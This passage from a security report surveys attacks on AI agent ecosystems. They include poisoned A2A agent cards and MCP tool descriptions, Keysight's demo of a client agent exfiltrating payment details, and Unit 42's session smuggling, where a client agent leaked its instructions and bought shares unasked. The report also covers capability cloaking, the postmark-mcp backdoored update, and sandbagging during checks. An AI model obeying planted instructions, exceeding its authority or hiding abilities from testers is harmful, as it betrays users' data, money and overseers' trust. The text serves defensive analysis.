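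These experiments measure which tool the model picks, and a harmless tool with a boastful description would score just as well. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, also studied what happens after the agent picks the tool. They gave simulated agents a fictional user's personal details, in 11 fields such as name and address, with instructions not to disclose them. They then added malicious tools with attractive, valid-looking descriptions. The attack succeeded in 81% to 95% of cases across ten scenarios and four models. The agents leaked a significant amount of private data but still completed the users' tasks almost as well as before, so a user would have had little reason to complain.

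### Advertising and manipulation

Every provider has to advertise to some extent. The makers of MCP recommend putting usage examples in tool descriptions, and in tests by Faghih and colleagues, adding them also increased a tool's use. That increase is fair, because the examples help the model understand the tool. Sneh and colleagues compare less helpful edits to search engine optimisation, in which websites compete for a higher place in search results.

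An instruction telling the model to choose a tool is fairly easy to object to, because it contains no information about the service. Claims are harder to judge. Active maintenance is a good reason to prefer a tool, but claiming it is deceptive if the company abandoned the tool last year. A program that reads only the description can't tell whether the claim is true, so it can't distinguish advertising from manipulation in the cases where the distinction matters most.

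Suspicious wording is also a poor guide to which descriptions are exaggerated. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles and then tone down anything obvious. The most effective style imitated expert advice or a recommendation from other users. Descriptions in this style won at least 95% of requests on four of the five models, but only 22.5% on GPT-4o, where chance was 17%. Five models then judged whether the descriptions looked suspicious, making 40 judgements for each type of description. They flagged blunt claims to be the best 15 times, the original descriptions 4 times and the toned-down, invented expert endorsements never.

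A client could instead have a model rewrite every description in neutral language before comparing them. Sneh and colleagues tried this, and it worked well against the fixed boasts, cutting their share of requests on Grok 3 Mini from 89% to 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance. It worked less well against tailored descriptions, which still won 63% of requests on GPT-OSS, down from 74%. Their method didn't change the tools' names, which can also be boastful. A neutral rewrite also can't correct a false statement of fact.

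Competition might limit exaggeration if models became wary of exaggerated descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested a group of eight servers, six with manipulated names or descriptions and two with plain ones. Three of the five models consistently chose a plain server and explained that it was the most straightforward, while the other two still chose an exaggerated one. The test covered only one service, which gave the time, so it is weak evidence at most. Any such effect would also offer no protection when only one provider exaggerates.

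### Ranking by something other than the description

Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. They didn't test this, and its success would depend heavily on the details.

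The record should measure results, such as the share of bookings that the hotel honoured or the difference between a quoted exchange rate and the published one, rather than just how often agents use a tool. If an exaggerated description makes a model choose one tool seven times as often as an identical rival, a usage count will make that tool look seven times as popular. A ranking based on the count would then send it even more work.

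Measuring performance would have helped in the currency converter case, since anyone can check an exchange rate. It is less useful when a result is hard to judge or takes months to appear. It also doesn't detect theft that leaves the result intact. The malicious tools Mo and colleagues tested barely affected users' tasks, so they could have scored very well while collecting personal data.

A reputation score based on client ratings can cover qualities that are hard to measure automatically. Its main weakness is the Sybil attack, in which one attacker creates many clients. Suppose a rogue hotel agent has ten honest one-star ratings. If its operator sets up 190 fake clients that each give five stars, the average rises to 4.8. Fake clients are easy to create because they are only programs, and they can send realistic requests before rating the agent.

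A registry can make fake ratings more expensive by accepting ratings only after a paid transaction. But an operator who books from itself loses only the registry's fee. At a fee of 5 euros, the 190 fake ratings would cost 950 euros, which might be a good investment for someone who steals payment details. Giving more weight to ratings from established clients makes fake accounts less useful, but also makes it harder for honest new providers to build a reputation. Neither measure stops an intruder who takes over a well-rated agent, as in the SpiderLabs scenario, because the intruder starts with the victim's score.

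However a score is produced, the client should get it from the registry and keep it separate from the card. Otherwise a provider can write a good score into its own description. GPT-4.1 was somewhat more likely to use a tool when its description claimed 100,000 users, even with no evidence for the claim.

With fixed routing rules, agents don't compete for tasks through their descriptions. If a developer has assigned currency questions to the converter by name, RogueAgent won't receive them, but neither will a better converter until someone adds it to the rules. Rules that select by skill or tag are weaker because providers write those too and can list skills their agents don't have.

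Blankenstein and colleagues tested a method in which a small model picks out the tools that can do the task, and ordinary code then chooses one of them at random. The small model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The method spread requests much more evenly among interchangeable tools, and an exaggerated description can't improve a tool's chances in the random draw.

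But they tested it on honest descriptions. If the filter accepted RogueAgent's claim to do everything, RogueAgent would enter the draw with the converter and win half the currency questions. If its operator registered nine more copies, the ten rogue agents together would win ten out of eleven. Random choice therefore needs a list of candidates that an attacker can't join just by writing a card, and a limit of one entry per operator.

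## Instructions hidden in an agent's description

Card poisoning, the planting of instructions in an agent card, can do more than win a task for the card's publisher. The instructions in RogueAgent's card only changed which provider got the currency question. Another card might contain an instruction for the client agent's model to send the user's details to an outside address.

Suppose a registry returns six cards for the Lisbon booking, and one belongs to a city guide that can't book rooms. The model reads all six before it picks Harbour Stay. If it also follows an instruction in the guide's card, the damage happens while the client is still planning. The guide's server never receives a task, so a log of the providers the client used would list only Harbour Stay.

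Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore place the security boundary where the card's text enters the model's context window, rather than at the first message to the provider. Checking the provider's replies comes too late to stop this kind of attack, which can happen without any reply from the provider.

### Keysight's hotel-booking experiment

In March 2026, Keysight, a company that makes test equipment, published a step-by-step account of card poisoning. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated client agent that finds providers through A2A and books hotels with their help. The client's model could use five tools:

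- fetch something from a web address
- send data to a web address
- delegate a task to another agent
- list the available tools
- run Python code on the client's own system and read the output

The model doesn't operate these tools itself. It writes a request to use one, and the client's ordinary software carries the request out.

The experiment went as follows:

1. The client fetched the cards of all its providers and stored them. It did this at start-up or at regular intervals, before any user had asked for anything. The description in one card contained the attacker's instructions.
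2. A user asked the client to book a hotel. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning*, a reprint of the post, lists what the request contained: a name, a city, the dates of the stay and payment card details.
3. The client assembled a planning prompt from its own instructions, the user's request, the full text of every stored card and the list of tools. It asked the model which agent should handle the booking and what steps to take.
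4. The model returned a plan with an extra step at the start. The client was to send the whole booking, including the payment details, to an outside address that the poisoned card supplied. Only then would it delegate the booking to the hotel agent in the normal way.
5. The client carried out the plan in that order.

The client sent out the user's data before the real booking began. The booking then went ahead, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Keysight recorded the network traffic from when the agent card arrived until the payment details left. This is stronger evidence than a test that only examines what a model writes, because it shows the client's software acting on the plan.

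This is still a single demonstration. The post gives no success rate and its text doesn't name the model, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. Keysight also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells CyPerf, a product for testing network defences. Keysight announces in the post that CyPerf 26.0.0 can simulate card poisoning, which lets customers check whether their security equipment blocks the traffic.

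Keysight reports no test of whether a card could cause a theft when the client chooses a different provider. It describes only one provider, the hotel agent, and the client gave that agent the booking. If the hotel agent's operator was the attacker, they might have received most of the guest's details anyway. A theft through the card of an agent that wasn't chosen would be more worrying. This is plausible because the client put every stored card into the planning prompt, so one poisoned card could affect every request until somebody removed it.

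### From stolen data to commands

The same route could lead to command execution because the client had a tool for running Python. The model's requests to send data and to run code reach the client's software in the same form, a tool's name and some content. If one card can get the model to request the first, another might get it to request the second. The client would then run the attacker's program with its own access rights.

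The damage would depend on where the code runs. On a developer's laptop, it might be able to read saved passwords and private files. In an isolated environment with no network connection or user data, it could do much less damage.

Keysight's test showed data theft but not command execution. The Python tool was available, but the plan in the experiment didn't use it. A model might be more likely to reject unexpected code than an unexpected web request, so the success of one attack wouldn't show how often the other would work.

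Cohen, a researcher at the security company Zenity, had made broader claims in a 2025 conference talk, *One Agent to Rule Them All*. Cohen attributed the weakness to clients that add a card's text to their own instructions. According to the abstract, a malicious agent could use this to steal data, send phishing messages, disable the system and spread to other parts of it, all without being detected. Cohen also proposed exploiting a model's false statements, and users' trust in them, to get people to install the malicious agent. The abstract has no success rates for these attacks.

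Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar presented a more systematic study, *Agent Card Poisoning: Measuring Discovery-Layer Injection Attacks and Defenses in A2A Systems*, at the ICSCAN conference in 2026. According to a summary by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the study showed in a controlled test system that manipulated cards can redirect client agents to addresses an attacker controls, and it compared ways of detecting such cards. The summary includes no numbers. The result differs from Keysight's in that the task itself goes to the wrong address, rather than a copy of the data leaking beforehand.

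Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured how well detectors recognise poisoned cards (covered in a later section), but not how often a working client follows the instructions in them. A2ASecBench didn't include card poisoning among its six attacks. The best evidence on success rates comes from tests of MCP tools.

### The confused deputy

The model in Keysight's client had permission to send data to web addresses. The client's software correctly carried out a valid request, but the request served the attacker instead of the user.

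Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system only checked whether the compiler had permission.

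In the hotel experiment, the client agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the guest's payment details and can reach the internet, while the attacker can only write a description. The client's software checks whether the model may use the sending tool, just as the operating system checked the compiler's permission, but neither checks whose wishes the action serves.

Hardy's compiler could in principle have avoided the mistake by using the user's permissions to open the file, since the user had supplied its name. A client agent can't easily do the same, because a model's plan has no reliable record of which text led to each step. Asking the model to explain its plan isn't dependable either. In the SpiderLabs demonstration, the model's written reasoning treated a sentence from RogueAgent's card as the client's own instruction.

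A2A's logins, encryption and signatures don't limit what the model does with a card's text. Limiting what the client can do helps more, since a card can't make a client use a power it doesn't have. A client that can send data only to approved addresses couldn't have carried out the first step of Keysight's plan. Developers can also keep card text away from the model that plans the work, but they need another way to choose a provider.

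### Poisoned tool descriptions in MCP

MCP has the same weakness. When an application connects to an MCP server, it loads the names and descriptions of the server's tools into the model's context, where they stay while the model handles the user's requests. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in those descriptions. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, puts poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned agent cards in the same class of threat.

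The main measurement from 2025 is by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and created extra tools with poisoned descriptions. In each test, the model saw the server's genuine tools and one poisoned tool, then received an ordinary request from a user. The researchers recorded which tools it tried to call. (The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but its three groups add up to 1,497.)

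An attack succeeded only if the model tried to use a genuine tool to do the harm. The poisoned tool never had to run, so this closely resembles a poisoned card from a provider that isn't given the task. The success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

The rate depended on what the description tried to change:

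| Aim of the poisoned description | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a detail of a normal action | The user emails a colleague, but the agent addresses the message to the attacker | 46.7% |
| Add a harmful action when the user needs the poisoned tool's apparent function | The user asks for the time, and the agent reads a private login key | 36.7% |
| Add a harmful action to an unrelated request | The user creates a file, and the agent first reads a private login key | 26.7% |

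The most successful attack also made the smallest change. The user had asked for an email to be sent, and the attack changed only the address. The last row is closest to Keysight's experiment, where the model added a step to a normal booking.

The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction and did what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training does little to stop these attacks because it teaches models to recognise harmful content, while the attacks involve ordinary actions such as reading a file. In about 19% of failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool directly. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but the attacker had still influenced the model.

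Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. The rate did not rise consistently with size. With reasoning on, it was 42% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27% for 14 billion, 59% for 32 billion and 51% for 235 billion.

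### Why a planted order sometimes does nothing

Putting a command in a description is often not enough to make an agent follow it. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these instructions had a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for those the researchers had written for descriptions.

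Their explanation is that a tool's result is the newest text the model has, so an instruction there looks like something to deal with next. The model has had many descriptions from the start, and a bare command in one of them doesn't indicate when it applies. The successful descriptions linked the harmful action to something the user was likely to ask for. A client that passes a test using commands from an older benchmark may therefore still be unsafe.

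Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Where You Inject Matters* by placing identical instructions in different parts of an agent's working environment. An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a project's documentation files as when it appeared in its code or data files. As in MCPTox, when the attacks failed, the agents had mostly ignored the instruction without openly rejecting it.

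Guo and colleagues didn't test agent cards, but a card resembles documentation more than data because it explains what an agent does and how to use it. If models trust cards as much as documentation, card poisoning would be easier. However, the pattern varied between agents, so developers would need to test the model they use.

### Results from 2026

Attackers can use a model to improve poisoned descriptions. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite them repeatedly, using test results as feedback. They used the MCPTox cases in which the user's request is unrelated to the poisoned tool. The highest success rate was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, up from 48.2% with the original descriptions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain was less than two percentage points.

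The GPT-3.5 Turbo results, which include the largest headline figure, are among the least certain. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 48.2% for that model as their starting point, but MCPTox reports only 1.2% on the same group of cases in its basic setting. The two papers' results are fairly close for most of the other models they both tested. A different version of the model or a different way of counting valid answers might explain the gap.

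Limiting the length of descriptions stops some attacks. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier attack methods on another benchmark. The most successful one worked 81.2% of the time but needed descriptions about 40 times as long as normal ones. Under a length limit, its success rate fell to 31%. A limit is easy to add, but it can't be the only defence, because the paper also introduces short, natural-looking changes that succeeded about 95% of the time.

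Newer models seem to resist poisoned descriptions better on average, but not in every case. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to an agent. The table shows how often older and newer models from the same companies called the malicious tool in three attacks that relied on the tool's description.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
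|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 72% | 78% | 75% | 38% |
| C7 | 75% | 55% | 30% | 50% |
| C8 | 45% | 18% | 25% | 0% |

The newer model did better in four of the six comparisons and worse in two. A fourth description-based attack failed on every model. Two other attacks exploited a weakness in how WebMCP registers tools, not the wording of a description, and still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on average across the three newer models.

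These rates can't be compared directly with those from MCPTox. In the WebMCP test, the attack succeeded if the model called the malicious tool, which MCPTox counts as a failure. For Dai and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen values.

### How far the results apply to agent cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten types of card manipulation apply directly to MCP, so it's reasonable to expect card poisoning to work on many clients. But the MCP percentages aren't estimates of how often it would succeed.

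Cards are riskier than descriptions from an MCP server, which a person or company usually decides to connect before the model reads its descriptions. An A2A client that searches an open registry may read cards from dozens of strangers for a single request, and any of those cards could contain an attacker's instructions.

MCP is also riskier because its tools often run on the user's own machine with access to files and accounts, and a server can change its list of tools during a session. An A2A client that can only delegate tasks has no file-reading tool for a poisoned card to misuse, but the card might still influence which agent gets the task or how much of the user's information the client includes in it. Keysight's client was more exposed because it combined open-ended tools with full card text in the same prompt, so its result is weak evidence about a client that can only delegate.

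## Agents that do not do what they claim

An agent may not behave as its card describes, even if the card looks harmless and comes from a real company. Harbour Stay's card might advertise cancellations that its agent can't make. It might also omit that the agent sends guests' details to a marketing firm, or claim that the agent meets a payment security standard when no auditor has checked. Someone will discover the first problem as soon as they try to cancel a booking, but the data sharing can go unnoticed through thousands of successful bookings. Checking the compliance claim would require internal company records that clients never see.

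Claims about quality are just as hard to check. One of the public cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected advertises 94.7% accuracy, which they treat as unsupported. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the task, the data and who measured it. Two annotators labelled the public cards as benign, suspicious or malicious from the text alone, so a "benign" label doesn't mean that anyone tried the agent.

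### Capability cloaking

Li and colleagues define capability cloaking by subtraction. Take everything the running agent can do, remove everything its card declares, and whatever remains is hidden:

hidden abilities = actual abilities − declared abilities

Here is how that works for a dishonest version of Harbour Stay's agent:

| Ability | On the card | In the running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search for rooms | Yes | Yes |
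| Book a room | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a booking | Yes | No |
| Send guests' details to a marketing firm | No | Yes |

Subtracting the agent's declared abilities from its actual ones leaves one hidden ability, sending guests' details to the marketing firm. The reverse subtraction leaves cancellations, which the agent claims it can make but can't.

Taken literally, the definition also covers almost every honest agent. A booking agent writes logs, retries failed payments and reports errors to its developers, and no company lists all of that on a card. Li and colleagues have harmful abilities in mind, but the formula has no term for harm, so somebody still has to decide which undeclared abilities matter. The client also can't subtract the declared abilities from the actual ones, because it sees only the card.

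### How often descriptions and code disagree

When a tool's code is public, researchers can compare it with the tool's description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 MCP servers and found that 775 of them (35%) had at least one tool that didn't match its description. In about three quarters of the mismatches, the tool's main function differed from the description. The rest had side effects that the description left out, and their share is the closest thing to a measurement of cloaking in real software.

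Most of these mismatches probably come from carelessness. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 (32%) gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 (29%) didn't describe what a tool returns. It attributes these problems to a habit of writing the code first and the description last. MCP's Python toolkit can also generate a tool's description from a comment in the code, so a programmer who changes the code but forgets to update the comment publishes a false description.

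A client that treated every mismatch as an attack would reject about a third of the servers in the first study. An attacker can also pass off a deliberate omission as sloppy documentation. An outsider usually can't compare an A2A agent's claims with its code, because the code stays on the operator's server.

### The cloaking test in A2ASecBench

Li and colleagues put one cloaked agent into each of A2ASecBench's travel, healthcare and finance systems and ran 100 ordinary tasks in each domain. They counted the attack as a success if the system did not detect the cloaked agent, and it succeeded every time in all three domains. They also compared each system's task performance with and without the agent.

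| Domain | Score without the cloaked agent | Score with it | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 | 20% |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 | 22% |

The 100% success rate is unsurprising. Li and colleagues describe nothing in their sample system that compares an agent's behaviour with its card, and a system without such a check will miss every cloaked agent, however crude. They also don't specify what the system would have had to do to count as aware.

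This cloaked agent was crude. The instructions printed in the paper told it to invent every answer, multiply all numbers by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and add a banner stating that all the data was fabricated. A search for the word "fabricated" would have exposed it. The test therefore shows how little the sample system checks, but not how well a careful attacker would do against a system that does check.

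The test agent is also a poor fit for the definition of cloaking. Its instructions forbade it to use tools, files or the network, so it had few abilities to hide. Its problem was that it lacked the abilities listed on its card. The fall in scores is roughly what a useless agent would cause if the system kept trusting it. If it replaced one of the three remote agents, received a third of the tasks and failed them all, scores would fall by about 33%.

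An agent that really hid an ability might not lower the scores, just as the data-stealing tools that Mo and colleagues tested barely affected users' tasks. The drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Li and colleagues tested a defence, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, but only against four of the other attacks.

### Skills that are dangerous together

An agent's card can list every skill and still mislead a client that considers skills one at a time. Suppose Harbour Stay's agent has one skill that looks up a guest's past bookings and another that emails an itinerary to any address. Both are ordinary conveniences, but used one after the other, they can send a guest's travel history to a stranger.

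Guirao Aguilera and colleagues use the term "skill chaining" for an attack that exploits the client's tendency to judge each skill separately and miss what the skills can do in combination. Comparing the agent's declared abilities with its actual ones won't reveal the problem, because its card lists every skill.

A reviewer could check the skills in pairs. A card with 10 skills has 45 pairs, which is manageable. But the two halves of a harmful combination may belong to different providers, and a client that uses six providers with 10 skills each has 1,770 pairs to check, plus sequences of three or more. It would be quicker to mark the skills that read private data and those that send data out, then look for ways to get from one group to the other. This check depends on accurate descriptions, so a cloaked skill would escape it too.

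Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also warn about agents whose skills don't fit their stated purpose, such as a weather assistant that offers cryptocurrency transactions. These mismatches are much easier to spot, since reading the card once is enough.

### The postmark-mcp update

An agent can pass a genuine inspection and become malicious later. The clearest example is a tool, the MCP server postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Users downloaded it from npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages.

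According to the original disclosure by the security company Koi, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the package worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. The address was on a domain that Koi linked to the package's developer, who could then read whatever users' assistants sent, including invoices and password resets. The developer also impersonated Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, by copying the code from Postmark's official repository and publishing it on npm under the same name.

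The package still sent email after the update, so a description of it as an email tool would still have been accurate. The assistant had no reason to notice anything because each message went out successfully.

Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but postmark-mcp seems to have been legitimate for a much shorter time. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded it on September 15, 2025. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates the first malicious version, 1.0.16, to September 17. If both are right, all the clean versions came out within about two days. Users may have relied more on the familiar name than on any experience with the package.

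The amount of stolen email is also uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, and estimated 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total, so the weekly figure can't have lasted long. Koi calls its numbers a guess, and it sells a product that looks for this kind of change.

After Koi contacted the developer, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. But copies that people had already installed kept sending emails to the outside address until someone uninstalled them.

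Users of a package can examine version 1.0.15, keep it and refuse the update. Clients of a remote agent lack this protection because an A2A provider runs on its operator's server, where the operator can replace the program between tasks. The operator also writes the version number on the card, so clients cannot rely on it to detect a replacement.

Inspecting an agent at discovery can show, at best, what it was like on that day. Even a program that never changes may behave differently when a condition is met for the first time, such as a certain date or a booking above 5,000 euros. The agent may also depend on another company's model, and its behaviour can change when that company changes the model, even if the operator does nothing.

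### Trial tasks

A client or a registry can test an agent before giving it real work. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes DAWN, a framework in which language models write challenges to check whether an agent performs as advertised. A successful trial proves that the agent could do that task at that time. Trials are good at exposing missing abilities. For example, one request to cancel a booking would reveal that Harbour Stay's agent can't do so.

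Trial bookings are much worse at catching occasional theft. Suppose an agent steals payment details from one booking in 200, chosen at random. Fifty trial bookings have only a 22% chance of including a theft, and about 600 are needed for a 95% chance. The testers also have to notice the theft. They could book under an invented name with an email address that they use nowhere else, and see who writes to it. But a thief might wait months before using the address, or never use it.

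Those odds also hold only if the agent treats trials like any other booking, but its operator may be able to tell them apart. Trial requests might all come from the registry's network, arrive just before approval or use a payment card reserved for testing. A few lines of ordinary code could then switch off the theft for anyone who looks like a tester. Volkswagen did something similar in its diesel cars, using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

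Wibowo and Polyzos also mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly during checks to hide what it can do. This would require a model that can recognise a check and conceal its abilities, but a dishonest operator could misrepresent an agent without such a model.

Testers can make trials harder to recognise by sending them from many ordinary-looking clients and continuing them after the agent is approved. They would also have to pay for real rooms and sometimes send a real guest, which gets expensive quickly. A registry that tests on behalf of thousands of clients could afford far more of such testing than one travel assistant.

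### Certificates for capabilities

Trial tasks can't establish that a company handles health records lawfully. For claims like that, the client needs evidence from somebody who has inspected the company's practices. Wibowo and Polyzos describe AgentFacts, a format that separates what a provider asserts about itself from what others have attested. It comes from NANDA, a project to index agents across the internet. Under this format, a claim to comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data, would need a signature from an accredited issuer.

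A signature on an audit statement proves that the issuer made the statement about the agent. The statement may still be false if the audit was poor or something has changed since. An agent can also behave well only during trials, just as a company can prepare for an audit and relax afterwards. Expiry dates and surprise inspections reduce these risks but don't eliminate them.

The choice of issuer also matters. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, proposes signed tokens that list an agent's capabilities and expire after a set time. The scheme lets the organisation that runs an agent issue its token, so Harbour Stay could certify its own booking agent. A client could then hold Harbour Stay responsible for the claim but would have no better reason to believe it. Rodriguez acknowledges that a token doesn't prove that an agent is online or competent.

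The scheme treats an agent's capability category as part of its identity, so an agent that moves from hotel bookings to payments needs a new identifier and a new token. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the operator's honesty, because an operator who secretly adds the ability to sell guests' details will keep the old identifier.

### Proof of which code is running

Certificates can also cover the code itself. In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the certificate for a skill that runs on the agent's own system includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code. Changing even one line changes the fingerprint. If postmark-mcp had carried such a certificate for version 1.0.15, version 1.0.16 wouldn't have matched it.

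The skill's author signs the certificate, so the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed a new one for the malicious version. An independent registry can add its endorsement, which would help if the registry reviewed the new code first, but the design makes that optional.

For tools on a remote server, the InterSAGE certificate fingerprints only the interface, meaning the format of requests and replies. An operator who started copying emails on the server wouldn't need to change the interface, so the certificate would still match. InterSAGE's registry also checks a fingerprint of an agent's whole program when it issues the agent's identity card, but that check alone doesn't show that the operator is still running the same program a month later. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a design and leave performance tests to later papers.

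Remote attestation comes closer to proving which program a server is running now. The server's hardware measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement, which the client compares with that of a reviewed version. Clients can then detect that an operator has swapped the program after approval, as long as they keep requesting fresh measurements.

Attestation proves which program is running, but a reviewer still has to work out what the program does. If the program contains a rule for recognising testers and the reviewer misses it, the agent will pass both attestation and trials. Some of what determines an agent's behaviour may also lie outside the measured program, such as instructions stored in a database or a model that another company runs. And if the program sends guests' details to Harbour Stay's records, as a booking system must, attestation can't show what the staff do with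 them afterwards.

### Watching what the agent does

Monitoring continues after approval, so an agent can't escape it by behaving well only during trials. Li and colleagues recommend checks that flag behaviour inconsistent with an agent's card. For example, a client could flag a hotel agent that asks for the user's work password or quotes a room at several hundred times the normal price. The price check would have caught the cloaked agent in their benchmark.

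Cards aren't precise enough for a monitor to check much more than this. Harbour Stay's card describes a skill that "reserves a room for given dates, city and budget". It's unclear whether that skill includes asking for a passport number, which only some hotels need. A monitor that blocks the request would stop some honest bookings, but one that allows it would let a thief collect passport numbers.

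The location of the harmful action also affects what a monitor can see. With postmark-mcp, the extra recipient appeared in users' email logs. Koi advised users to search those logs, as did the security company Snyk in *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025). Koi's software had flagged the package because the new version behaved differently.

A remote agent leaves much less evidence on the client's side. If Harbour Stay's agent sends guests' details to the marketing firm from its own server, the client's monitor records only a correct booking, which matches the card's description.

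## From a trusted connection to leaked data and harmful commands

Once a client agent accepts a provider, a dishonest operator can misuse the data sent with the task, have the provider ask follow-up questions to get more, or send replies that lead the client to do something the user never asked for. The operator doesn't have to break in, because the client opened the connection and expects to exchange messages over it.

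### Data sent with the task

Suppose the travel assistant books the Lisbon room through a dishonest agent. The agent's operator gets the guest's booking and payment details just by accepting the job. If the assistant's developer designed it to send the whole conversation as context, rather than only the necessary fields, the operator might also learn that the guest is going to Lisbon for medical treatment.

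A provider can encourage a client to send too much data. The Unit 42 team at Palo Alto Networks warns that an attacker can write a card's skills and sample requests so that clients reveal sensitive context or login details. For example, every sample request on a hotel agent's card could include a passport number and a home address, and a model that copied the pattern would send both. Here the client sends the data to the provider it chose, whereas theft during planning requires a tool that can send data to an outside address.

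Malicious add-ons for agents often contain more direct instructions of this kind. A 2026 study by the security company OX Security found that 44% of the agent skills it flagged contained instructions to send data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

Better vetting at discovery might keep out an operator who plans from the start to misuse bookings. It wouldn't help if an intruder took over an honest hotel agent a year later, because clients would keep sending that agent the same details.

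### Follow-up questions

In late 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it calls "agent session smuggling". A malicious provider slips extra messages in between the client's request and the final answer during an open A2A session, a continuing exchange in which the agents keep track of earlier messages. The team built a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the provider, and demonstrated the attack in two ways.

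In one demonstration, the research assistant extracted information from the financial assistant. The user asked the financial assistant for their investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. By the end, the financial assistant had disclosed its instructions, its list of tools, the technical descriptions of those tools and its whole conversation with the user, none of which was needed for the briefing.

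Between the news request and the briefing, the financial assistant's log has 17 entries recording the two agents' extra exchanges. An ordinary user would probably have seen only the briefing. The researchers saw the rest because they used a developer's interface that displays every internal step.

### An unauthorised share purchase

In the other demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to spend the user's money. The user again asked for news. The research assistant sent back extra "processing requirements", and the financial assistant then used its stock-buying tool to buy ten shares. The news summary arrived afterward as usual.

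This attack worked because the client's tool could buy shares without asking the user to confirm, and the model that read the provider's messages could use that tool. Unit 42 also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. Some companies publish this information, and an attacker could otherwise get it by asking questions, as in the other demonstration.

The evidence is limited to these two demonstrations. Unit 42 built both agents, gives no success rate and says it hasn't seen anyone use the attack in the wild.

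The demonstrations also don't test discovery, because they begin after the client has chosen the research assistant. An attacker could get chosen with a fake or exaggerated card. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself, and it acknowledges that signed cards wouldn't stop someone from compromising a trusted agent. If a bank had used a verified research service for years, an intruder who took over the service could ask the bank's agent the same questions.

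### Why memory helps the attacker

An attacker who puts a malicious instruction in an email or a document must guess in advance which tools the agent has, what the user wants and what wording the model will accept. If the guess is wrong, the attacker can't rewrite the text during the task.

A malicious provider in a continuing session can find these things out. It can ask what the client can do and then write a request that fits. It can also split a suspicious request into smaller ones. Questions about the user's interest in technology shares, or about what the user has already asked, sound reasonable from a research service. Each answer stays in the client's context window, so the next question looks like part of a normal conversation.

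The provider can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused once may keep refusing, and an attacker may learn from each refusal. Earlier research by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, which Unit 42 cites, found that models' defences were not robust against people who attacked over several turns. A provider that runs on a language model can carry on such a conversation without a person.

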